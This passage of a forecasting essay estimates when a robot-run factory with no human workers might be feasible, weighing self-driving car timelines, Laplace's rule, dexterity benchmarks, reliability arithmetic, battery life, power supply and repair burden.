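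Brooks was known as a pessimist in 2018, but in January 2026 he concluded that he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had expected special freeway lanes for driverless cars and, by 2025, a conversational agent that remembers past conversations. He also says he was far too optimistic that research funders would respond to ageing populations; they didn't, and the basic research on care for the elderly did not get done.

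Rodney Brooks judges his taxi prediction more leniently. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them anywhere within its area would arrive in a major US city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like this, eight years early. Instead of marking the prediction red, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but depend on people in the background.

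This has some merit. In the summer of 2026, a Waymo dropped Brooks off somewhere other than his house after he had spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support. But he invented the category only after the service existed, so anyone using his record as evidence should count this forecast as a miss. To his credit, the looser definition he now uses for his 50-city forecast makes that forecast easier to disprove.

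### What the companies promised

Forecasters can also compare published plans with what happened. Brooks keeps a list of twenty dates for self-driving cars that major executives had announced by 2017. By January 2026 eighteen of the dates had passed, and by his count the companies had missed all eighteen. He collected the list as an example of hype and judges it by a strict definition of self-driving, so someone else might count a few of the dates as met. Even so, a forecaster who believed the industry's dates in 2017 would have done very badly.

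Waymo's own record is better over short periods. It added the two cities it had promised for 2025, and in 2026 it passed the ten that Brooks thought it had a good shot at reaching. But Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) reported in February that Waymo might reach more than 20 cities that year, and by the autumn it had 15. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in December 2026 UA.News was still quoting a figure from earlier in the year of more than 500,000. An operator with a working product therefore seems to have been too optimistic by roughly a factor of two when looking one year ahead.

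### A goal that nobody has reached

We can measure delays only for machines that eventually worked. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for goals that people have pursued for years without success.

Suppose engineers have the same unknown chance p of reaching the goal in every year, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values:

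∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

The probability of n + m failures in a row is 1 / (n + m + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that failure continues for m more years, once n years have already gone by:

P(failure for m more years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 50 years of failure, the chance of ten more failed years is 51/61, or about 84%, so the chance of success within the next ten years is about 16%.

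The assumed deadline for the robot factory is the end of 2040, which leaves 14 years from the end of 2026. It isn't clear when people began trying to build one, so the table uses three assumed starting dates.

| Assumed start | Years of failure | Success within 10 years | Success by end of 2040 | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 50 | 16% | 22% | 51 |
| 1996 | 30 | 24% | 31% | 31 |
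| 2016 | 10 | 48% | 56% | 11 |

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who counts only robots with learned control as a serious attempt would choose the last row and get a probability more than double that in the first. The median wait, in the last column, is always one year longer than the wait so far. After 50 years of failure, it almost exactly matches Lee's median for self-sufficient AI, a much harder milestone. Lee is more pessimistic about the near future, giving less than 10% for the first 20 years where the rule gives 28%. The rule also assigns no probability to "never", because the chance of continued failure shrinks towards zero as the wait grows.

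This method's main weakness is that it treats all years alike, although effort, money and the ability of AI have all risen. One fix is to count effort instead of years. If we assume that each of the next ten years brings five times the effort of an average past year, they count as 50 years, and the chance of success within the decade rises from 16% to about 50%. But this also assumes that an extra dollar buys as much progress as earlier dollars did, which Argo's $3.6 billion gives reason to doubt. Years in which hardly anybody tried can make the estimate too low, because they count as failures but give little evidence of difficulty, as with the research on elder care that nobody paid for.

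The rule also treats a near miss the same as no progress, as self-driving cars show. At the end of 2007, twenty years after the Munich talk, it would have given a 38% chance of a driverless service by the end of 2020. That looks sensible, since Waymo launched one that year. But at the end of 2017 it would have given only 9% for the same deadline, though the cars had become far better in the meantime. The rule is a reasonable starting point when nobody can tell how close the engineers are, but otherwise it is better to examine the machines themselves.

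### Does learned control make the old cases useless?

Most of this history could mislead if Cotra is right that robots will pick up many physical tasks at around the same time. A Waymo car handles a wide range of situations, but it can only drive, and Cotra points out that such cars often have special-purpose parts for functions like route planning. A model that could learn to change a bearing, clear a jammed conveyor and load a lorry would not need a separate thirty-year effort for each task. Developers would go through the delay between demonstration and reliable work only once, and it would be shorter.

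Even Brooks agrees that robot makers have much better parts now. In his talk slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) calls this a golden age for putting robots to work. Phones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters have done the same for motors and batteries, and a $3 processor outperforms the main processor of a robot from 15 years ago.

But self-driving cars already rely on learning. Neural networks overtook older methods of labelling images in 2012, the year of Brooks's first ride and before Waymo began commercial service. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and it then proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which meant making a hundredth as many mistakes. Broader training may help with rare cases, but they took years of work in self-driving cars, so far the best-documented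 example of learning machines in the physical world.

Other delays begin only once the technology works. Waymo still has to obtain cars, open depots and hire people to run them. In the autumn of 2026, it announced that it was coming to Toronto, with a goal of carrying its first riders there in 2028. A better driving model would not shorten that wait much.

This second reply is convincing for mass deployment but less so for the empty robot factory. Most of what slows Waymo down comes from spreading to new places, whereas the factory has one site, one owner and no passengers. Rare failures still matter there, because the robots have to deal with every jam and broken part for 365 days, and nobody may go in to help. Learned control is therefore a good reason to expect an earlier demonstration, but a weaker reason to expect the full year to follow soon after.

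### A starting figure for the empty factory

If robots first run the cluster alone for a single day in 2030, an assumption that may be generous, adding the three delays from self-driving cars puts the full year in 2038, 2043 or 2063. Only 2038 meets the deadline. The two longer histories in the Laplace table give 22% and 31%. The example will use a starting estimate of 25% by the end of 2040, an assumption consistent with these figures.

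Someone who gives learned control more weight could reasonably start at 40%. Any starting figure already accounts for skill, energy, repair, permission and the supply of robots, because earlier machines had to overcome their own versions of these obstacles. Multiplying it by separate estimates for each condition would therefore count the same difficulties twice. The forecaster can instead use it to check the figure that those separate estimates produce.

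## Forecasting dexterity and reliable skill

To estimate when robots could do every physical job in the invented factory, a forecaster needs to know how well robots do such jobs now, how fast they are improving, and what level of performance would be enough.

### What robots could do at the start of 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed 14 tasks for the research institute Epoch AI. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots now in use. For each task, they judged the machine that did it best, whatever its shape. They assessed how often it succeeds, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs, and whether the skill transfers to new objects and places, then assigned the task to one of five stages.

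| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown separate skills under severe restrictions | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have shown most of the skills, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
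| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and it pays | Picking and placing varied items, navigating underwater |

Robots are in real use for all three navigation tasks, but for only one of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, warehouse picking. Navigation tolerates larger errors, because a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course but can't grasp a glass if its hand is 10 centimetres off. In warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle one. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Outside the 14 tasks, Rivière and Denain mention thousands of autonomous haul trucks that work in remote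 mines with little human oversight, which may be the closest heavy industry has come to running by itself.

The reviewers Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, developers have trained the robot on one task in one setting, and they advise assuming that its skills don't transfer unless someone has shown that they do. They worry less about speed. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but can work 20 hours a day. Compared with a person on an eight-hour shift, those longer hours make up for being two and a half times slower, so a factory robot would still do less in a day. In a home, speed may not matter, since the owner can go out while the robot folds the washing.

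Some of the verdicts rest on thin evidence. No reliability figures have been published for the underwater robots, so the review infers a rate well above 99% from years of commercial use. That is a reasonable guess, but a commercial service can involve a lot of human help, as Waymo's does. The figure for cables comes from the battery maker CATL, which claims that its own humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. If that is true, one of the trickier jobs in the invented factory is already close to solved.

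### Scores from simulators and real robots

Every robot tested on a benchmark attempts the same tasks, so repeated results should show a trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives scores from two benchmarks. Robots reached 89.4% success on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but only 12% on BEHAVIOR-1K, which tests whether a robot can finish whole household chores. The AI Index calls these chores "real household tasks", but BEHAVIOR-1K also runs in a simulator. The gap is therefore between shorter and longer tasks, and neither score comes from a home.

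The length of the chores alone could explain much of the difference between the two tests. A robot that got each step right 89.4% of the time would finish a 19-step chore about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the two tests used different models. The nearest thing to a newer score from real homes is Figure's 56% in 30 unfamiliar homes, on chores the company chose.

Public rankings of robot models are not much help in predicting dates. They show which model is better, though no model leads everywhere, but a forecaster needs to know how often the best one fails. Real trials are also scarce because, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains, each one needs a robot and somebody to put the objects back afterwards. In RoboArena, volunteers compare models two at a time on real arms. Some volunteer teams left many of their comparisons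 unfinished, and the organisers now mark models that have few results. NVIDIA's staff run RoboLab-120 themselves, which prevents this problem, but they test fewer models and only in simulation.

The most useful evidence would be long runs on real robots with a count of how often people stepped in. Rivière and Denain found very few such runs. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours, during which it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. The robot failed on about five napkins but kept working, so forecasters should count failures and interventions separately. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for six months, but that remote operators had to handle many awkward cases. It doesn't say how many.

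A day without help is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A robot that needs help once every eight hours on average still has a 5% chance of getting through 24 hours without any, and one that needs help once a day has a 37% chance. DYNA's run makes it likely that its robot needs help less than once per eight-hour shift, at least with napkins, but is only weak evidence on whether it needs help once a day or once a year.

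### Fifteen chores and a silver bodysuit

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged robot makers to build robots that could do 15 chores, each of which he demonstrated. They included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robot had to be a general-purpose machine, work by itself and take no more than ten times as long as he did, and the video had to be uncut and at normal speed. He chose chores slightly too hard for the robots of the time, which had little sense of force or touch and could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them. He guessed that they were accurate only to between 1 and 3 centimetres.

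Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* opens by saying that the test's creator expected the challenges to take years. But in his own answer, he says he expected some of the easy ones to be solved within a month or two, harder ones over the next six months, and the most difficult after a year or a year and a half. His original post allowed three to ten years for one challenge, hanging up a dress shirt. Physical Intelligence announced solutions to most of the list after three and a half months.

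Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) claims only ten, because the robot broke the rules by peeling the orange with a metal tool. Other teams completed two more, one involving a door with a round knob and the other a pair of rolled socks. In January 2026, Holson still listed the dress shirt, the orange, one of the doors and a stricter version of the key task as unclaimed in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Holson had wanted the keys dropped into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table.

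Physical Intelligence's robots achieved this result with plain grippers and no force sensors. Cameras on the wrists record how the rubber fingers and the object deform, and the model estimates the force from that, for instance when a knife presses peanut butter into bread. Holson had thought that spreading and using a key would need a sense of force, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" cameras and simple grippers.

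It was also evidence for broad training. For most tasks, the company needed less than nine hours of new data to adapt a model already trained on many other robot tasks. It also adapted an ordinary vision-language model with no robot training, which failed every task and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the robot model.

But the robot model completed the tasks only 52% of the time. The contest required only one good video, and a robot with that success rate has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. According to Understanding AI (2026), Lee's newsletter, the robot took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, and learned to turn a sock from 176 successful examples. Nobody showed that it could do the same with another sock on another table, and Holson suspects it might fail. He thinks each step towards more general skill takes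 about ten times as much data. Even so, he has shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

His second list adds kinds of tasks that the first mostly left out. Some need speed, such as catching an egg thrown from three feet away, or speed and strength together, such as hammering a nail flush with the wood. Others are long or involve a partner, such as frying an egg and sliding it onto a plate, or carrying a coffee table through a door with a person. Putting on a duvet cover, which he calls "the grand-daddy of challenges", has a 46-minute limit. He also stopped asking for videos at normal speed because he couldn't get companies to post them.

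More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of the new tasks. The same summer, a humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has, but Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that robots at the games struggled to hammer nails. Scientific American noted that most of the sprinters crashed into the padded wall at the end. There has been some progress on the old list. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) relays a Chinese company's claim that its robot peeled an orange without tools.

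Holson knows the field well and was still too pessimistic about the first list, which should make anyone cautious about saying that a chore is a decade away. The second list, however, has already gone unsolved for twice as long as most of the first did. This is only weak evidence that the new tasks are too hard, because companies don't have to try them, and Physical Intelligence says that even its ten successes were not a focused research project.

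### How reliable is reliable enough

A job usually has many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and a failure at one step doesn't affect the others, it gets through n steps with probability

pⁿ

A task with twenty steps, each with a 99% success rate, therefore succeeds only 82% of the time. A robot that does one task a minute with a 99% success rate fails about every 100 minutes, or almost five times in an eight-hour shift of 480 tasks. To fail only once per shift, it needs a success rate of about 99.8%.

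| Success rate per task | Twenty tasks in a row | Average time between failures, at one task a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 100 minutes |
| 99.8% | 96% | About 8 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | About 7 days without a break |

The arithmetic underestimates the success rate if the robot can notice a mistake and try again. With one independent retry per step, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.99%, and the 20-step job succeeds 99.8% of the time. A parcel robot with a mediocre grip can therefore still be useful. But retrying helps this much only if the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A robot that misjudges a transparent bag will probably misjudge it again, and some mistakes, such as breaking an egg, can't be undone by retrying.

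The acceptable failure rate depends on what it takes to fix a failure. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed for quality. About 2,000 were rejected, but a person can refold a towel in a few seconds. A dropped gearbox that jams a conveyor is much more expensive.

### Turning the error rate into a date

It is better to follow the error rate than the success rate. An improvement from 98% to 99% looks small but halves the number of failures, and so does an improvement from 99.8% to 99.9%. If errors halve every d months, the time needed to get from an error rate e₀ down to e₁ is

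T = d × log₂(e₀ / e₁)

Going from 99% success to one failure per shift means cutting errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 480, a factor of 4.8, or about 2.3 halvings. This takes about 18 months if errors halve every 8 months, and about 54 months if they halve every 24.

The starting success rate matters just as much. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. Reaching 99.8% would take about 3 years at the faster pace or 9 at the slower one for the T-shirts, and about 4½ or 14 years for the jeans. A forecast based only on T-shirts would be years too early for a laundry that also takes jeans.

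In an optimistic forecast, *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki argues that by the end of 2026 robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% reliability across general tasks in the real world. He calls the claim "very provocative" and bases it on how many things developers can still increase, such as simulation, video, practice in real use and computing time. Even if he were right, getting from 90% to one failure per shift would take almost 4 more years at the faster pace and 11 at the slower one.

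Both paces are assumptions, because nobody seems to have published error rates for the same varied set of physical tasks, on real robots, over several years. Self-driving cars provide a rough check. If Waymo's software took all of the past ten years to get from the 99% that Lee recalls to 99.99%, its errors halved 6.6 times, or about once every 18 months. That rate falls between the two assumed paces, though nobody measured either percentage precisely.

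The formula also applies only while the tasks stay the same. When a company moves its robot from towels to shirts, the error rate jumps and the countdown starts again. Faster learning could make those jumps smaller. In August 2026 Generalist, a robotics company, said its new model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI claimed its own model could do the same after a single video, for tasks up to ten minutes long. These would be large advances on a warehouse robot in China that, according to Understanding AI, needed five minutes of training for every new product. But both companies were describing their own models, and completing a new task once doesn't show that a robot can complete it 479 times out of 480.

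Long jobs can also exceed a robot's memory. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of what it has done, while rebuilding an engine takes hours. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI that he wasn't worried, because general AI companies will solve the planning and robot companies need only supply skills that last five to ten minutes. The newsletter doubts that the two separate so cleanly, since people often change the plan because of what they find as they work, as a mechanic might after discovering a cracked bolt.

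### Bad hands or bad control

Cotra mostly blames software for the limits of today's humanoids. Brooks thinks their hands are bad too, and that the usual way of training them can't make them dexterous. A skilled person can test this for a particular task by controlling the robot. If the person succeeds, the body is good enough for that task and the software is at fault.

By this test the evidence is mixed. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them remotely, so their hardware was good enough to tend bar even though their software wasn't. The household challenges also favour Cotra's view, since better training let robots do more with the same grippers. But the hardware ruled out two tasks, however intelligent the software. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and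 it says the same gripper cannot peel an orange without a tool.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks points out that the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none with enough strength and durability for real industrial work. He also objects to the training data Figure and Tesla were collecting, because videos of people using their hands record movement but not force or touch.

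Brooks argues that the success of neural networks with speech, images and text doesn't show that they can learn dexterity from large amounts of data alone, because engineers first prepared the data in those fields to suit human senses. Speech systems, for instance, divide sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. If touch is as important to dexterity as those parts of a voice are to understanding speech, a system trained only on videos of hands never receives the most important information.

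Brooks published this in September 2025 and mentioned Holson's 15 tasks as examples of the difficulty. Three months later, a robot without touch had done most of them, which counts against the strong version of his argument. Touch was evidently not necessary for spreading peanut butter, but it may still be necessary for doing so 99.8% of the time. A model that infers force from camera images also can't do so when the fingers are out of sight, as when somebody feels for a screw behind a panel.

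Better touch sensors exist. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a human-sized hand from Sharpa with 22 degrees of freedom and more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip. Holson says touch sensors in general are expensive, delicate and still far worse than cameras. Touch is therefore partly a problem of price and durability, which manufacturers often solve, though it can take a long time.

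Brooks also forecasts that deployable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He gives no threshold for "pathetic", so anyone using this forecast would need to supply one, such as a minimum share of Holson's 30 tasks that a robot on sale can do 99% of the time. The forecast narrows his earlier window of 2030 to 2040 for dexterous hands, since both forecasts can be right only if the hands arrive after 2036.

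A factory without workers might not need dexterous robot hands if, as Lee suggests, people redesign the other machines to suit less dexterous hands. Rivière and Denain mention a related view that manufacturers have already given most repetitive handling to special machines, so better robot hands would automate few additional jobs. If that is right, Brooks could win his bet about hands and the factory could still run. The hard part would be unplanned work such as clearing jams, which nobody can redesign in advance to suit the robots.

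Cotra's side of the dispute depends on whether AI models gain physical skill as their general intelligence increases. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this for the AI company Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics* by letting general chat models control robots. In one test, a model controlled a robot arm in a simulated kitchen to do tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, choosing each movement based on images and the gripper's force sensors. The best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts, and several never did. No model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

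The researchers got these results by pausing the simulator while the models generated each command. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could issue only one every few seconds.

The chat models did much better when they only supervised a separate network, trained on robot movements, that controlled the arm. Supervision made results slightly worse on tasks the network could already do, even with the best models, but the strongest models helped on tasks it couldn't do alone. Newer models were also better at noticing when a movement was about to fail.

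The arm was the same throughout, so the difference came from control, as Cotra would expect. But it came mainly from training on robot movements, and much less from a more capable chat model. Her forecast still holds if more intelligent AI systems learn to produce that training quickly, and some of the tested models could already train simple controllers for themselves. Progress in conversation and coding seems unlikely to produce dexterity without a lot of practice on robots. For the empty factory, it looks promising to have a trained network do the routine work and a general model deal with surprises.

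### A skill estimate for the empty factory

One failure per shift is tolerable when a person can walk over and fix it. In the hypothetical factory, nobody can do that, so the forecast depends on how many failures the robots can fix for one another.

Suppose that each robot does one task a minute around the clock, and that a failure no other robot can clear puts it out of action for the rest of the year. (These are assumptions, as are all the dates and percentages below. Worn-out machines are a separate problem.) If such failures occur at a rate of λ per robot per year, average output over the year, as a share of normal, is

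(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

This falls to one half when λ is about 1.6. A robot does 525,600 tasks in a year, so the cluster can tolerate one permanent failure in about 330,000 tasks. If other robots can clear 99% of failures, it can tolerate one ordinary failure in about 3,300 tasks.

| Failures that other robots can clear | Highest tolerable failure rate | Years from 99%, errors halving every 8 months | Years from 99%, errors halving every 24 months |
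|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 330,000 | 7.8 | 23.4 |
| 90% | 1 in 33,000 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 1 in 3,300 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 330 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The countdown begins when robots reach 99% on all the work in the cluster, which they are far from doing now. In this example, the countdown is equally likely to begin at the start of 2029, 2032 or 2036, the two paces are equally likely, and robots can clear 99% of failures. Four of the six combinations reach the required level before January 2040, when the last people would have to leave, which gives a probability of 67%. Brooks may also be right in a way that matters here, if some necessary job needs hands nobody can yet make. Allowing one chance in four for this lowers the skill estimate to 50%.

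If robots could clear only 90% of failures, just two of the six combinations would be in time, and the estimate would fall to 25%. Companies could help forecasters by publishing how often their robots clear one another's failures.

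## Forecasting energy supply and repair

The skill estimate for the invented factory assumed that its robots are charged and in working order. Problems with charging or repair could delay the date even if control software improves quickly.

### Battery life and spare robots

Most full-size humanoids run for only a few hours. When critics complained that a new companion robot from the Chinese maker UBTECH would not last the night, the company replied that two to four hours is typical of the industry (TechNode, 2026, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*). Figure's current model runs for about four hours (heise online, *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*). The S1, from the Chinese company Galbot, has the longest running time, at up to eight hours, and can change its own battery (Gonzales, 2026, *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to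 8 Hours*).

A robot's advertised battery life is usually a maximum, and heavy work shortens it. According to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*, an early version of Agility Robotics' warehouse humanoid, Digit, had a 1,000 watt-hour battery that lasted 3 hours on light duty and 1.5 on heavy duty. In 2024 Agility gave a running time of up to eight hours, depending on use, but a year later it advertised expanded batteries that lasted up to four. Those figures probably describe different workloads, so a forecaster needs the running time for the job in question.

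Suppose a robot works for w hours and then charges for c hours. The number of robots needed to keep one post staffed around the clock is

(w + c) / w = 1 + c / w

If a robot works for four hours and then charges for an assumed two, each post needs 1.5 robots. Agility had the same ratio in 2024, when its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said that two Digits could work while a third charged. *Here's what it could cost to hire a Digit humanoid* (Crowe, 2024) reports that she hoped to raise this to four working robots for each one charging, and perhaps ten. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company wants the next Digit to work more than 20 hours a day.

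| Working and charging pattern | Robots per post |
|---|---|
| 2 hours of work, 2 hours of charging (assumed) | 2.0 |
| 4 hours of work, 2 hours of charging (assumed) | 1.5 |
| Digit in 2024, two working while one charges | 1.5 |
| Agility's target for the next Digit, 20 hours a day | 1.2 |
| Agility's most ambitious ratio, ten working while one charges | 1.1 |
| 8 hours of work, 5-minute battery swap (assumed) | 1.01 |

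Swapping batteries almost removes the need for spare robots, but the owner has to buy spare batteries. UBTECH's demonstration robots can swap batteries too, though Jacobs writes in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that continuous factory work will also require better power management and more durable joints.

Heat can limit a robot's working time more than its battery does. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) quotes Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis on the Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids. A year or two ago, it could carry a light box for about five minutes before it had to cool for 30 to 60, so keeping one post continuously staffed would have taken 7 to 13 robots. Operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest, which means about 1.7 to 3 robots per post. That is fast progress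 on a problem that has little to do with AI. The article leaves open whether other makes overheat as badly, since Unitree saves money on components.

Short running times make robots more expensive to use but need not delay the first factory without human workers by much. An owner who wants to show that such a factory is possible can buy twice as many robots, and machines that stay in one place can be plugged in.

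### Power for the site

Judging by its battery figures, the early Digit draws an average of about 330 watts on light duty and 670 on heavy duty. A thousand posts of heavy work would need about 0.7 megawatts before charging losses, which is little compared with what the ovens, presses and battery lines of a robot factory would use. The invented cluster will already have a grid connection, because it has to run with staff for a year before the test to establish its normal output.

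The last requirement is to keep the power on for 365 days. A long power cut is harder to recover from in a plant with no people, because robots with four-hour batteries would stop wherever they were, and any stranded away from a charger couldn't reach one when the power came back. Backup generators could prevent this, or the owner could keep a few charged robots in reserve to rescue the others.

A new factory can open only when its building, its power line and transformers, and the generating capacity are all ready, so the opening date depends on the slowest of them. Where the grid is crowded, a large new customer can wait years for a connection. For example, if the building takes two years and the connection takes five, the factory stands idle for three. Waits vary so much by location that forecasters should ask the local network operator rather than rely on a national average. An owner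 can avoid some of the delay by choosing a site with spare capacity or generating electricity on site, although getting turbines and permits also takes time.

Waiting times matter most if robots multiply quickly. Over a five-year wait, robots' demand for power would grow to 1.8 times today's if their number kept doubling every six years, but to 32 times if it doubled every year, as Forethought thinks possible. A billion robots, the top of Lee's range for a full workforce, would draw about 670 gigawatts if they all did heavy work around the clock. That is roughly a fifth of the world's current average electricity output, excluding the energy needed to make the robots.

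People also maintain the power system. In April 2026 the Chinese utility State Grid announced plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs for grid maintenance and substation inspections, according to Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). But State Grid is a state company, and according to the same article, government purchases and subsidies have created most of the demand for humanoids in China. Inspecting a substation is also much easier than rebuilding one. Energy supply for autonomous industry, unlike for the single cluster, depends largely on the ability to repair the power system.

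### Two ways to measure the burden of repair

Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the average number of operating hours before a machine needs repair. The failures here are faults in the robot's own body, such as a worn gearbox, and not tasks that a healthy robot gets wrong. Mean repair time is the average number of hours from the breakdown until the robot is back at work. Together they give availability, the share of time for which a robot is fit to work:

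Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 200 hours and a repair time of 20 hours is available 200/220, or 91%, of the time. Ten extra robots for every hundred would cover for those under repair. Charging increases the number needed. If robots work four hours and then charge for two, each post would need 1 + 2/4 + 20/200 = 1.6 robots.

Availability leaves out how much work a repair takes. A robot may spend 18 hours waiting for a part and then need only two hours of labour, or two robots may work on it for ten hours each. When robots do the repairs, a second measure matters more:

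Repair share = labour-hours per failure / MTBF

If each failure takes 10 labour-hours to fix and robots run for 200 hours between failures, the fleet spends 5% of its work on repairing itself. If each takes 20 labour-hours and the MTBF is 20 hours, the share is 100%. Such a fleet does nothing but repair itself, so it can neither make anything nor grow. (The formula assumes that repair work wears a robot out as fast as any other work.)

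The more slowly robots make repairs, the larger the share of the fleet's work that repairs take up. In the household challenges, Physical Intelligence's robots took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. If they were equally slow at repairs, a job that takes a technician two hours would take a robot 8 to 20 hours. With a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 200 hours, repairs would take up a bearable 4% to 10% of the fleet's work, but with an MTBF of 20 hours they would take up 40% to 100%.

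### What companies have reported from the field

Companies rarely publish the inputs to these formulas. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) says no company likes to volunteer the average number of hours between unplanned interventions, and advises buyers to ask for it.

The best-documented case is BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's previous robot model loaded sheet-metal parts. The company's own account, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, describes an 11-month deployment with more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. The running time is the more useful figure because it shows how limited the use was. It amounts to only about 125 ten-hour shifts, or six months of working days for a single robot.

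Figure AI describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no count. Five failures in 1,250 hours would mean a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 250 hours, and 25 would mean 50 hours. Even with no failures, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the MTBF was above about 420 hours. There were failures, and the forearm failed more often than any other part. It held three joints and a circuit board that passed signals to the wrist, all in a small space that was hard to cool. Figure's engineers removed that board and the moving cables from the next model.

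Figure also set targets for the BMW robots, including no human interventions during a shift. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure gave no data on how well the robots met them. But *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, reports that BMW plans to use the next model to sort parts. This suggests that the breakdowns were at least tolerable.

In a later and much longer test, Figure's robots sorted packages for 200 hours without a break, with a charged robot replacing each one whose battery ran low. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, an investor pointed out that the same packages kept coming round on a loop, which made it a test of reliability more than of useful work. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, said that a faulty robot can also walk off for maintenance while another takes over. The 200 hours therefore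 measure how long a group of robots kept one post staffed, and each robot's MTBF could have been much shorter.

Shorter runs give even less evidence of reliability. The Next Web (2026) reports that a wheeled robot moved containers for more than eight hours in a Siemens factory in Germany. A robot that breaks down every 20 hours on average has a 67% chance of running for eight hours without a breakdown.

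Agility has the largest published total of operating hours among these cases. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) cites a stock-market filing in which the company claims more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Interesting Engineering reports that about 75 Digits are in service, so the average robot has run for less than 900 hours. In the filing, Agility assumes that the next version will last five years. At 20 hours a day, that would be 36,500 hours, about 40 times the current average, so the fleet has not run long enough to show whether the assumption is right.

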